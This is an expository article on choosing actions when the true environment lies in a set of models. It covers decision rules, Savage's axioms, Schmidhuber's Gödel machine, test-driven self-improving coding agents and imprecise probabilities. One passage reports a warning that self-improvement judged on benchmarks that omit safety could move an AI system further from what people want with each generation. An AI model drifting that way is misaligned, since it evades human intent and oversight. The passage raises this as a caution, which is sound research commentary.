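# Choosing actions when the environment is only known to lie in a set of candidate models

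## Expected utility when the environment is not known

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The agent assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible outcome. For each option, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the highest sum. Often the agent knows the utilities but not the probabilities. It may know only that the probabilities lie within some range, or that one of several rival models is correct. The theory alone doesn't settle what the agent should do then, so economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several rules for such cases.

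### Agents, environments and values

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent performs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for every possible history. An environment, written μ, gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward for every history and action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) uses these definitions for environments of almost any kind.

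A policy covers the agent's whole future, including what to do if things go wrong. The statistician Leonard Savage argued for treating such a plan as a single decision. This is the "Look before you leap" principle in *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954). Savage admitted that nobody could follow it to the letter, even when planning a picnic, but it is a convenient idealisation because it leaves the agent with only one choice to make.

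Together, π and μ fix the probability of every history. For a history of two steps, with actions a₁ and a₂ and responses e₁ and e₂, that probability is

π(a₁) × μ(e₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁e₁) × μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂).

The value of the policy is the average utility of the histories it might produce, weighted by these probabilities:

V(π, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) × U(h).

In the simplest case, U(h) is the sum of the rewards in the history, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Kim and Lee discount later rewards by a constant factor at each step, so that the sum stays finite even if the agent never stops. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lets U be a more general function of the history than a sum of rewards.

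Whichever U the agent uses, half of the factors in the probability of a history come from μ, so the formula has no numerical value until μ is specified. Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in *Gödel Machines* (2003) when he wrote down a goal for a program that rewrites its own code. His formula takes an expectation under a "possibly unknown distribution μ from a set M". If the agent knows μ, each policy has one value and the best policy is the one with the highest. But if it knows only that μ is in M, each policy has one value for each member of M, and "maximise expected utility" does not specify how to compare policies using these values.

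Not knowing which model in M is true doesn't matter if one policy is best in all of them, but usually no policy is. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) gives the smallest possible case, in which there are two actions and two states of the world, and each action is better in a different state. He says that maximisation is then "logically impossible", and that the most anyone can look for is a reasonable way to choose.

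### Risk and ambiguity

A gambler at a fair roulette wheel doesn't know where the ball will land but does know the probabilities. Decision theorists call this risk. When the agent doesn't know the probabilities either, they speak of ambiguity, or of Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. (Usage varies. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, follows the economists' habit of opposing "risk" to plain "uncertainty".)

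*Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2009) gives an example of ambiguity. A public health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but may cause others. The official does not know the probability of death with the vaccine or without it.

Most real problems involve both risk and ambiguity. Risk is the uncertainty within a single environment μ, which assigns probabilities to outcomes. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about which μ is the true one. The value V(π, μ) already averages over the risk, so only the ambiguity remains when the agent compares the entries in a policy's list.

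### Where the candidate set comes from

The set M can have quite different origins, and they affect how far the agent should trust it.

The candidate set may record what the agent knows, or can derive from facts and assumptions it accepts. Schmidhuber's M is such a set, and so is Manski's identification region, which contains everything that remains possible given certain assumptions and unlimited data of a certain sort. Suppose that the records of three clinicians confine the probability of surviving under some treatment to the intervals 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. The intervals are wide because nobody saw how patients who got a different treatment would have fared under this one. If the three groups of patients have the same survival probability, it must lie in all three intervals, so between 0.5 and 0.6. Collecting more records of the same kind would not narrow the range, because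 they would not show those outcomes either.

A confidence region, by contrast, reflects a shortage of data and shrinks as data come in. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, starts from the frequencies in a sample of n cases and takes in every distribution within a distance r of them, where

r = √[(k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

k is the number of possible outcomes and δ is the tolerated chance that the region misses the truth. The distance is total variation, which for two outcomes is just the difference between the two probabilities of success. With two outcomes, δ = 0.05 and 60 successes in 100 trials, the candidate probabilities of success run from about 0.45 to 0.75. With 6,000 successes in 10,000 trials they run from about 0.585 to 0.615. A region like this is a credal set, meaning a closed convex set of probability distributions (convex because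 any mixture of two members is also a member).

Simeone also shows how using the region guards against overestimating utility. If an agent treats the sample frequencies as the true probabilities, then in large samples an action's true expected utility is below the agent's estimate about half the time. If the agent instead maximises the lowest expected utility over the region, the true expected utility of the chosen action is below that lowest value with probability at most δ.

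Finally, M may be a class of hypotheses that a modeller has picked, perhaps because they are easy to compute with or seem plausible. Kim and Lee's definitions start from a countable class of environments, and some theorists make the class large enough to include every computable environment. Nothing guarantees that a class picked by a modeller contains the true environment. The assumption that it does is called realizability, and many theorems about learning depend on it. Simeone warns that choosing a family of models biases every decision that relies on that family.

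A guarantee that holds "for every member of M" is sure to apply to the true environment only if M contains it. If M is a confidence region, the guarantee's failure rate has a known bound, but for a class chosen by a modeller it depends on realizability (whether the class contains the true environment), and the probability of that may be impossible to quantify. The usual decision rules do not help with an environment that nobody thought to list. Manski explicitly says that decision theory deals with "known unknowns" and leaves other unknowns aside.

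### Four rules

Suppose then that the agent accepts some M. Four rules cover most of what people have proposed:

- The unanimity rule prefers π to π′ only if V(π, μ) > V(π′, μ) for every μ in M.
- The averaging rule puts a prior, that is, weights w(μ) adding up to 1, on M and maximises the weighted average Σ w(μ) V(π, μ).
- The worst-case rule maximises the lowest value, min V(π, μ) over M.
- The regret rule minimises the largest shortfall over M, where the shortfall of π in μ is the value of the best available policy in μ minus V(π, μ).

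Economists call the worst-case rule maxmin expected utility, and statisticians call it Γ-maximin. Some versions of the unanimity rule also allow ties.

The rules can disagree, as in the case of a farmer who must plant crop A, B or C and has two rival models of the season's rainfall, μ₁ and μ₂. Each model gives probabilities for wet and dry weeks, so each crop has an expected profit under each model. Crop A has an expected profit of 20 under μ₁ and 0 under μ₂. Crop B has 8 under both. Crop C has 14 under μ₁ and 5 under μ₂.

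| Crop | Value in μ₁ | Value in μ₂ | Average, equal weights | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 14 | 5 | 9.5 | 5 | 6 |

The best possible result is 20 in μ₁ (from A) and 8 in μ₂ (from B). Crop C falls short by 6 in μ₁ and by 3 in μ₂, so its largest regret is 6. The largest regret is 8 for A and 12 for B.

Averaging with equal weights picks A, the worst-case rule picks B, and the regret rule picks C. Unanimity ranks none of them, because in every pair, each crop does better than the other under one of the models. It would rule out a crop D worth 13 and 4, because C is worth more under both models. But a farmer who follows it needs something else, such as a habit or a default, to choose among A, B and C.

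The averaging rule's choice of A depends on the equal weights. Let w be the weight on μ₁, which reflects the farmer's opinion of the two rainfall models. Then A is worth 20w, B is worth 8 and C is worth 5 + 9w. Crop B is best when w is below 1/3, C when w is between 1/3 and 5/11, and A when w is above 5/11.

A prior turns ambiguity back into risk. Kim and Lee define a mixture environment, ξ, whose probabilities are averages of those in the class, weighted by the prior. The value of a policy in ξ is the average of its values in the members, with the same weights. An agent with a prior can therefore act as though it knew that its environment was ξ. As the history grows, Bayes' rule shifts the weight toward the members that predicted it best.

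The worst-case rule needs no weights, but it ignores a lot of information. If A's profit in μ₁ rose from 20 to 2,000, the rule would still pick B, since A's lowest value would still be 0. The regret rule would switch to A. However, the regret rule can also change its choice when an option it hadn't chosen becomes unavailable. If the seed merchant runs out of B under the original numbers, the best result in μ₂ becomes 5, from C. The largest regret for A drops to 5 while C's stays at 6, so the farmer switches from C to A, even though the farmer wasn't going to plant B. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out that regret measures an act by the consequences of all the other acts.

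Policies may also include lotteries. If the farmer plants A with probability 3/11 and C with probability 8/11, the largest regret falls to about 4.4, which is lower than for any single crop. Lotteries can also help under the worst-case rule, although they don't in this example. Under averaging, they never beat the best single option.

This sort of disagreement also occurs outside toy examples. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compares a decision rule that treats estimated probabilities as if they were true with rules that guard against estimation error within confidence regions of various sizes. The "as-if" rule ranks last by the worst-case criterion, second by regret, and first by a uniformly weighted average.

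### Savage's case for a single prior

Savage gave the best-known argument for averaging. It starts from preferences between acts, where an act specifies a consequence for every possible state of the world, and sets out conditions that a reasonable person's preferences should meet. The two that matter most here are the postulates P1 and P2. P1 requires the preferences to form an ordering, which means that the person can compare any two acts and the comparisons never form a cycle. P2 comes from the sure-thing principle. In Savage's example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republican would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would, so he should buy it without waiting for the result. Formally, P2 requires that if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states do not affect the choice between them.

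Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet these conditions, and a few more technical ones, chooses as if maximising expected utility under a single probability distribution. If the states of the world specify which member of M is the true environment, that distribution supplies the weights w(μ).

Each of the other rules breaks one of the conditions. Hill notes that the worst-case rule satisfies the ordering condition but violates the sure-thing principle, while the unanimity rule satisfies the principle but leaves some acts unranked. The regret rule doesn't give a fixed ordering, because it ranks C above A when B is on sale and A above C when it isn't.

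Assigning second-order probabilities to an agent's first-order probabilities does not preserve its doubts about them when it makes a decision. Averaging the first-order probabilities, weighted by the second-order ones, gives a single number for each event, and this is the only probability of the event that the decision uses. Savage credits Max Woodbury with this argument.

Still, people often read slightly too much into the theorem. It concerns choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention critics who point out that the derived probabilities need not be what the agent actually believes. Daniel Ellsberg also found that people knowingly violate P2 when they bet on unknown probabilities. It is also disputable whether reason requires P2, however natural it looks in the story of the businessman.

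Savage's axioms don't help anyone choose a prior. Savage acknowledged this, saying that two reasonable people with the same evidence may have different degrees of confidence in the same proposition, and that the theory is only a "code of consistency". Gilboa and colleagues think this is too weak a standard. Someone who initially gives zero probability to the claim that smoking is harmful will keep doing so whatever the evidence, without violating any of Savage's axioms. In the vaccine case, they find it irrational to pick a probability arbitrarily and then act as though one had grounds for it. They don't claim that the alternatives are perfect, since relying on a default favours the status quo and the worst-case rule violates P2, an axiom they find very appealing.

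How much this matters depends on the decision. A farmer with good reason to put w above 5/11 can plant A without settling on an exact figure. But if the farmer can't say even roughly how far to trust either rainfall model, Savage's axioms allow planting any of the three.

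## The Gödel machine: a self-rewriting program with an unknown environment

A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber first described this theoretical design in 2003 and revised the paper until 2006. The machine proves theorems about its own code, so he named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how formal statements can refer to themselves. Its proofs can use only what is in its axioms, which makes it an unusually clear case of choice in an unknown environment.

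### The initial program

The machine is an ordinary computer that runs once, for T time steps. Its initial software has two parts that run side by side. The problem solver interacts with the environment and can be any standard reinforcement learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for better software, which may replace the problem solver, the searcher itself or both.

The searcher works from axioms stored in the software. These describe:

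- the hardware, meaning how each instruction changes the memory
- the initial contents of the memory, including the software
- the rewards, and the costs of computing and acting
- whatever the designer knows about the environment
- arithmetic and probability theory
- the utility function.

There is nothing circular about software that contains its own description, since a program can print its own text.

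The searcher produces candidate programs, each paired with a proof about it. It can add a line to a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what it has just read in its own memory. These limits keep invalid steps out. Reading the memory lets the machine use its experience, because inputs from the environment are stored there.

The searcher runs programs that write proofs, because going through all proofs in order of length would take exponential time. Each program w has a probability P(w), which is lower for longer programs, and gets roughly that fraction of the running time. If w needs f steps to find a useful proof, the whole search takes roughly f / P(w) steps. Schmidhuber calls this optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. With ten possible instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions has a probability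 of 10⁻²⁰. The machine may later replace its searcher with a faster one if it can prove the change worthwhile.

### The target theorem

The utility of the machine's situation is the expected sum of rewards over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

Here s is the state of the machine, including its software, Env is the state of the environment, and E_μ is the expectation if the environment is μ. The formula gives the value V(π, μ) counted from the present, where π is the behaviour that the software produces. This value reflects the time spent on proofs, which the machine could otherwise spend earning rewards.

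The searcher tries to prove what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)].

The switchbit is a single bit of memory. If it is 1 at time t₁, the candidate program takes over; otherwise the old software carries on. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the proof and making the switch take time. The machine sets the bit to 1 once it has a proof of this inequality, and it has no other way to start the candidate program.

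This looks greedy, as though the machine would grab the first small improvement and miss a bigger one. Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem addresses this worry. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, and concludes that whenever the machine switches, switching has a higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. The proof takes only a few lines. If the bit stays at 0, the old software keeps running, and that software includes the searcher. The right-hand side of the inequality therefore already counts every rewrite that the searcher would go on to find and install. If waiting for one of them were better, the inequality would be false, and the machine could not prove it. (Strictly, this requires the axioms to be true, because consistent axioms can still have false consequences.)

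"Globally optimal" is a strong name for a result that compares switching now with continuing to use one particular searcher. Better programs may exist that this searcher would never find or could not prove to be better.

The machine need not wait for a perfect rewrite, either. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it should be able to prove that setting off is better than staying at home, and it can settle the details on the way. The machine also doesn't have to calculate the utility of making a rewrite or of not making it. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time the change takes, whatever the exact rewards. Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version of the target theorem with ≥ in place of >, under which the machine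 accepts any rewrite if it can prove that making it is at least as good as not making it.

The machine evaluates every rewrite with its current utility function, including rewrites of the utility function itself. It therefore won't adopt a new function merely because that function would assign enormous rewards.

### What an unknown μ does to the proof

The discussion so far treats E_μ as having a definite value, but the axioms may specify only that μ belongs to M. In Schmidhuber's examples, M may contain every distribution that a computer could calculate from the history, or only Markovian environments, in which the current input is enough to identify the environment's state. In the easiest case, the environment's behavior is fully known in advance.

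Schmidhuber also lists an environment that is an unknown deterministic program sampled from the Speed Prior, a probability distribution that gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. An axiom like this specifies both the set of possible programs and their probabilities, so the expectation can be an average over those programs, and the machine then follows the averaging rule. His example is a robot that must find hidden petrol depots before its tank is empty.

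He doesn't discuss which rule the machine follows when M comes without weights, so the answer here is an inference from his definitions. Suppose the only axiom about μ is that it belongs to M. A proof of the target theorem can then use no other fact about μ, so the same proof works for every member of M, and the rewrite must be better than waiting under each of them. If the rewrite is worse or only equally good under even one member, no proof exists, so the machine follows the unanimity rule and keeps its current code.

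The Gödel machine might not make a rewrite that is better under every candidate model in M, because it might be unable to prove that the rewrite is better. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

One of Schmidhuber's formulas supports this reading. To illustrate what the machine could prove about its future inputs, he gives a sample theorem that begins "∀μ∈M", or "for all μ in M". According to the theorem, if the machine's memory and input contain certain bits, then under every μ in M there is a time within the next 15,597 steps at which a particular six-bit pattern will arrive with a probability above 0.998. The target theorem has no "for all", so a designer could define the expectation differently, for instance as an average over M, but the average would need a further axiom to supply the weights.

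Experience lets the machine rule out a member of M only if it includes something impossible under that member. Suppose M has two members, and a coin lands heads 90% of the time under one and 10% under the other. After a hundred heads in a row, someone who started with equal weights on the two would be practically certain which was true. But a hundred heads are possible under both, so the machine can't deduce that either is false, and a rewrite must still be better under both.

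Schmidhuber notes that the utility function could reward good worst-case performance instead of expected performance. In his 2005 paper *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners*, he counts this flexibility as an advantage over an earlier design by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. He doesn't specify whether the worst case is over the members of M or over everything that might happen. If it is over M, then u becomes a single number, the lowest expected reward, and the machine will accept some rewrites that unanimity blocks. Suppose the current code is worth 10 under μ₁ and 40 under μ₂, and a rewrite is worth 11 under μ₁ and 12 under μ₂. The rewrite has the higher minimum, so a worst-case machine would install it despite the loss of 28 under μ₂.

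### An example with two environments

Suppose M contains μ₁ and μ₂, and the current code is worth 10 under both if it is not rewritten. The searcher is evaluating two rewrites, R1 and R2.

| Program | Value in μ₁ | Value in μ₂ | Average, equal weights | Lowest value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current code | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| R1 | 30 | 9 | 19.5 | 9 | 2 |
| R2 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 19 |

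R2 is the only rewrite the machine can prove better than its current code. R1 would triple the reward under μ₁ but earn 1 less than the current code under μ₂, so the target theorem for R1 is false if μ₂ is the true environment. After the machine installs R2, it can't switch to R1, because R1 would earn 2 less than R2 under μ₂.

An agent with equal weights would choose R1, and so would one that thought μ₁ fairly unlikely. If the weight on μ₁ is w, R1 is worth 9 + 21w, which is more than 11 whenever w is above 2/21, or about 0.095. The regret rule also picks R1, while the worst-case rule picks R2. By giving up R1, the machine guarantees that no rewrite it installs lowers its expected reward, whichever member of M is the true environment.

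A cleverer rewrite could recover most of the gain. Suppose that R3 starts with an experiment that costs 0.5 and identifies the true environment 95% of the time. If the result points to μ₁, R3 then behaves like R1, and otherwise it behaves like R2. Its values are

under μ₁: 0.95 × 30 + 0.05 × 11 − 0.5 = 28.55

under μ₂: 0.95 × 11 + 0.05 × 9 − 0.5 = 10.4.

Both are above 10, so the machine could install R3 if no other rewrite were available. Schmidhuber mentions that a rewrite might add experiments. But the machine has to commit to the whole plan beforehand. If it ran the experiment under its old code and the result pointed to μ₁, it still couldn't rule out μ₂, so it couldn't prove that R1 was an improvement.

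If both R2 and R3 are available, the program the machine installs depends on the order in which the searcher reaches them. Suppose it reaches R3 first and would reach R2 soon afterwards. The machine then skips R3 and waits for R2, because R2 is worth 11 under both environments and R3 is worth less than that under μ₂. In the opposite order, it skips R2 and waits for R3, because R3 is worth far more under μ₁. The Global Optimality Theorem holds in both cases, even though the installed programs differ.

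### Bewley's status quo

The economist Truman Bewley had already described people who choose in this way. Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, a paper he first circulated in 1986, drops Savage's requirement that a person can compare any two acts. Under the remaining conditions, he proves, a person's beliefs take the form of a credal set, and the person's preferences follow the unanimity rule. (The set's convexity makes no difference to the example above, because a program that is better under both μ₁ and μ₂ is better under every mixture of them.)

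Preferences like these leave many pairs of options unranked, so Bewley adds an assumption of inertia, one of several ways to choose between them. The person has a status quo and gives it up only for something they prefer. In one version, the status quo is a plan for the person's whole life. When an unforeseen option appears, the person changes the plan only if the new plan is better under every distribution. The Gödel machine treats its current code the same way, except that it also requires a proof and accounts for rewrites not yet found.

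Bewley calls inertia "an extra assumption which is consistent with rationality", and says that it would be equally rational to choose a plan that is incomparable with the status quo. Inertia also prevents one kind of exploitation. Someone who chooses arbitrarily among unranked options might trade A for B, B for C, and C for A minus a little money. With inertia, every trade is an improvement under every distribution, so a series of trades can't leave the person with less than they started with.

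Still, the machine favors its current code only because that code is already installed. If its initial code had been R1, worth 30 and 9, it would never have switched to R2. The program it ends up with can therefore depend on what its designer happened to write first, and nothing in the Global Optimality Theorem justifies that.

Inertia also does more harm when a person fails to plan ahead, as another of Bewley's examples shows. Someone will earn either 3 or 5 later, and puts the probability of the low income between 1/6 and 1/3. They borrow 2 to spend now. Insurance against the low income may then become available. Once they have borrowed 2, buying insurance isn't an improvement under every probability in the range, so they don't buy it. But with Bewley's utility function, a plan made at the start to borrow slightly more and buy a little insurance if it appeared would have been better under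 every probability in the range. R3 has the same advantage over running the experiment first and looking for a proof later.

### When M contains every computable environment

The larger M is, the less the machine can prove. Suppose that M contains every computable environment, and that a rewrite would change the machine's outputs. M then includes an environment that gives a reward of 1 at each step until the outputs first differ from those of the old software, and 0 from then on. This environment is computable because the old software is itself a program. The rewrite does worse there, so the machine can't prove that it is an improvement. (A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in a class this large.) Almost the only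 rewrites the machine can still prove to be improvements are those that produce the same outputs at the same times with less computing, provided that the axioms penalize computing.

Schmidhuber accepts that for some environments and utility functions, the machine can never prove a target theorem, but he argues that additional assumptions can make such proofs easy. In his example, the machine's initial problem solver is AIXI(t,l), Hutter's general-purpose agent, which must examine every proof up to a certain length before it acts. If repeatedly pressing a lever brings the highest possible reward, and the axioms include this fact, there is a short proof that the machine should stop preparing and start pressing the lever.

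In the example with two environments, an axiom that excluded μ₂ would let the machine prove that R1 is better, since 30 is more than 10. An axiom that gave μ₁ and μ₂ equal weights would do the same, since 19.5 is more than 10.

Such axioms are only as reliable as the designer's knowledge of the environment. If the designer excludes μ₂ and it is the true environment, the machine will produce a valid proof that installing R1 gains 20, install it, and lose 1. So even though the machine requires a proof for every rewrite, its guarantee depends on realizability.

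Schmidhuber also replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, humans can't do much either. This is a fair point about proofs, but people often make changes they can't prove beneficial. Someone who thinks μ₂ unlikely will try R1. Schmidhuber himself suspects that humans handle uncertainty in a way that differs substantially from traditional logic and expected-value calculations.

### Test scores in place of proofs

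Recent self-improving systems use tests instead of proofs. Zhang, Hu and colleagues argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that most changes to an AI system cannot be proved beneficial in practice. Their system starts with one coding agent built around a fixed language model. The agent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a change and edits its own code. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, 50 more if it can still edit code, and a total of 200 if it is among the best so far. After 80 rounds, the top score on SWE-bench, a collection of problems from real software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. Its successors, which use other language models, have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks.

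These systems follow the averaging rule. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, define the utility of an agent a as

U(a) = E[r(a, τ)],

where τ is a task drawn from a distribution D, and r is 1 if the agent solves the task and 0 if it doesn't. If each task counts as an environment, D is the prior. A rewrite that solves 20 more tasks out of 200 but fails 5 that the old version solved raises the score by 7.5 percentage points, whereas unanimity would reject it. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't favour the status quo either. It keeps weaker versions in an archive and sometimes builds on them, and the ancestry of its best agent includes two drops in score.

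In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's benchmark score was only weakly related to how well its descendants did. They therefore choose which agent to modify by pooling each agent's results with those of its descendants. They also prove that knowing exactly how good an agent's best descendant will be is enough to imitate a Gödel machine. But this result assumes that tests are repeatable, that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent's score matters, whereas the original machine has a single lifetime in which every reward counts.

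*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) restores the preference for the current version. The system installs a rewrite only if strong statistical evidence shows that its average score is higher, and it limits the total probability of ever accepting a rewrite that isn't an improvement. In one form of the test, the average gain over n paired trials must exceed √(2 ln(1/α) / n), where α is the tolerated chance of error in that test. With α = 0.05, a gain of 5 percentage points needs about 2,400 trials to pass, and with 200 trials the gain would have to be above 17 points. A rewrite passes only if every average gain that the data leave plausible is positive, which amounts to unanimity over a confidence region.

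However, the test still depends on an average over tasks, and the designers set the weights when they choose the tasks. An ability or safety property that no task measures gets no weight. In the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, Zhang and colleagues warn that if the benchmarks leave out something like safety, self-improvement could move the system's behaviour further from what people want with each generation. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let their system rewrite even the procedure that proposes changes, but they keep the distribution of tasks fixed.

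## Elga's two bets: beliefs given by a set of probabilities

The Gödel machine's candidate set lists environments, one of which is assumed to be the real one. The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley each developed a theory that instead uses a set of probabilities to describe what a person believes. Both hold that a single precise probability can be unreasonable when there is little evidence. In 2010 the philosopher Adam Elga replied with an argument based on two small bets. He concluded that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities, because no rule for acting on a set of probabilities is acceptable.

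### Why a set instead of a number

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54%, looks arbitrary. More brainpower wouldn't help, because the evidence is so unspecific. A range such as 10% to 80% seems to fit the evidence better.

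Chandler explains in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* why spreading one's confidence evenly over the possibilities doesn't solve the problem. Suppose someone knows only that a quantity X lies between 1 and 2. Spreading their confidence evenly gives a probability of 1/2 that X is in the lower half of its range. But they know just as little about 1/X, which lies between 0.5 and 1, and the same distribution gives a probability of only 1/3 that 1/X is in the upper half of its range, above 0.75. No single distribution is even over both quantities, but the set of all distributions over X's range doesn't favour either half of the range for X or for 1/X.

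Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, warns that such a set can mean two things. A person may have a precise probability but be unable to tell what it is, which Levi calls imprecision. The set then lists the possible values of that probability. Under what Levi calls indeterminacy, the person has thought clearly about the evidence and decided that any one number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". They have no unknown precise probability, and may use any probability function in the set to work out expected utilities. Only indeterminacy conflicts with Savage's theory. Someone with an unknown precise probability ought to make all their choices fit one number, but Levi does not require someone with indeterminate probabilities to use the same member of the set in separate decisions.

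Both theories represent the belief by a credal set. An option has an expected utility under each member of the set, and the smallest and largest of these are its lower and upper expectations. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) explains that Walley interprets the lower expectation as a buying price. If the probability of toothpaste runs from 0.1 to 0.8, a ticket that pays $100 for toothpaste has a lower expectation of $10 and an upper expectation of $80. The person will buy the ticket for anything under $10 and sell it for anything over $80, but isn't committed to either at prices in between.

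### Which options survive

A credal set often fails to single out one best option. Many theorists therefore use it to discard some options and leave the person free to choose among the rest. Three tests are common:

- Interval dominance discards an option if its upper expectation is below the lower expectation of some other option.
- Maximality, which Walley favours, discards an option if some other option has a higher expectation under every member of the set. This is the unanimity rule used as a filter.
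- E-admissibility, which Levi favours, keeps an option only if it has the highest expectation under at least one member of the set.

Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, picture the credal set as a committee of experts. An option is E-admissible if it is at least one expert's favourite. An option is maximal if, for each rival, at least one expert thinks it is at least as good as that rival, so a maximal option may be nobody's favourite.

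Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads, p, lies between 0.28 and 0.70. The person must choose one of six options.

| Option | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation | Tests it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | All three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | All three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | All three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | None |
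| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | Interval dominance, maximality |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | Interval dominance |

Option 4 fails every test because even its upper expectation is less than the 2.35 that option 5 guarantees. Option 6's range of expectations overlaps with all the others, so interval dominance does not rule it out. But maximality does, because option 1's expectation exceeds option 6's by 0.3 − 0.4p, which is positive for every p below 0.75.

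Levi and Walley disagree about option 5. Option 2 beats it when p is below about 0.41, and option 3 beats it when p is above 0.35. Some option therefore beats it at every value of p, so it is not E-admissible, which is Levi's criterion. But no single option beats it at every value of p, so it is maximal, which is Walley's. The worst-case rule also chooses option 5.

A lottery that picks option 2 with probability 20% and option 3 with probability 80% has an expected gain of 2.4 on both heads and tails, which is better than option 5 in either case. If the person can always use lotteries, maximality and E-admissibility keep exactly the same options. Walley thinks this assumption is reasonable, but Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, thinks cases where lotteries are available are the exception.

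Levi also objects that maximality ignores the size of the stakes. In his example, the probability of some state could be anything from 0 to 1. One gamble wins $55 if the state occurs and loses $45 otherwise, a second loses $45 if it occurs and wins $55 otherwise, and the person may also refuse both. For every probability, at least one gamble has a positive expectation, so refusing is never best. If the gambles instead win $45 and lose $55, refusing is best for probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. E-admissibility therefore allows refusal only in the second version, while maximality allows it in both.

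Walley worried that a person offered the two original gambles separately might refuse each in turn and gain nothing, although taking both would have gained $10 for certain. Levi saw no difficulty, because he thought anyone who expects both offers should consider them together. Elga's argument rests on a case of this kind.

### The argument for precise probabilities

Elga's bets concern some proposition H, for example that it will rain tomorrow:

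- Bet 1 loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if H is false.
- Bet 2 wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if H is false.

The person decides whether to take Bet 1 and then, immediately afterwards, whether to take Bet 2. They know from the start that both bets will be offered and that their opinion of H won't change in between. They care only about money, and every dollar matters equally to them. Taking both bets gains $5 whether or not H is true.

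If the probability of H is p, the expected gains are

Bet 1: 15 − 25p

Bet 2: 25p − 10.

Bet 1 is worth taking if p is below 0.6, and Bet 2 if p is above 0.4. Every value of p meets at least one of these conditions, so someone with a precise probability always has at least one bet worth taking.

Suppose that p ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. The expected value of Bet 1 ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of Bet 2 from −$7.50 to $10. Refusing a bet is worth $0, which lies inside both ranges. If the person considers each bet separately, all three tests permit them to refuse Bet 1 and then Bet 2, giving up a guaranteed $5. Elga finds this plainly irrational. He admits that he has no further argument for this, and asks the reader to imagine someone doing it.

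One way to forbid it is the midpoint rule, under which the person bets as if p were 0.45 and so values a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Elga objects that evidence that can't justify a probability of 45% can hardly justify a price of $45. *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with a further objection: the rule can lead to bets that fit no precise probabilities. Suppose that exactly one of three outcomes will occur, and that the probability of each ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. Each midpoint is 0.4, so the three add up to 1.2. Someone who priced $100 tickets on the outcomes one at a time would pay up to $120 for a set worth exactly $100.

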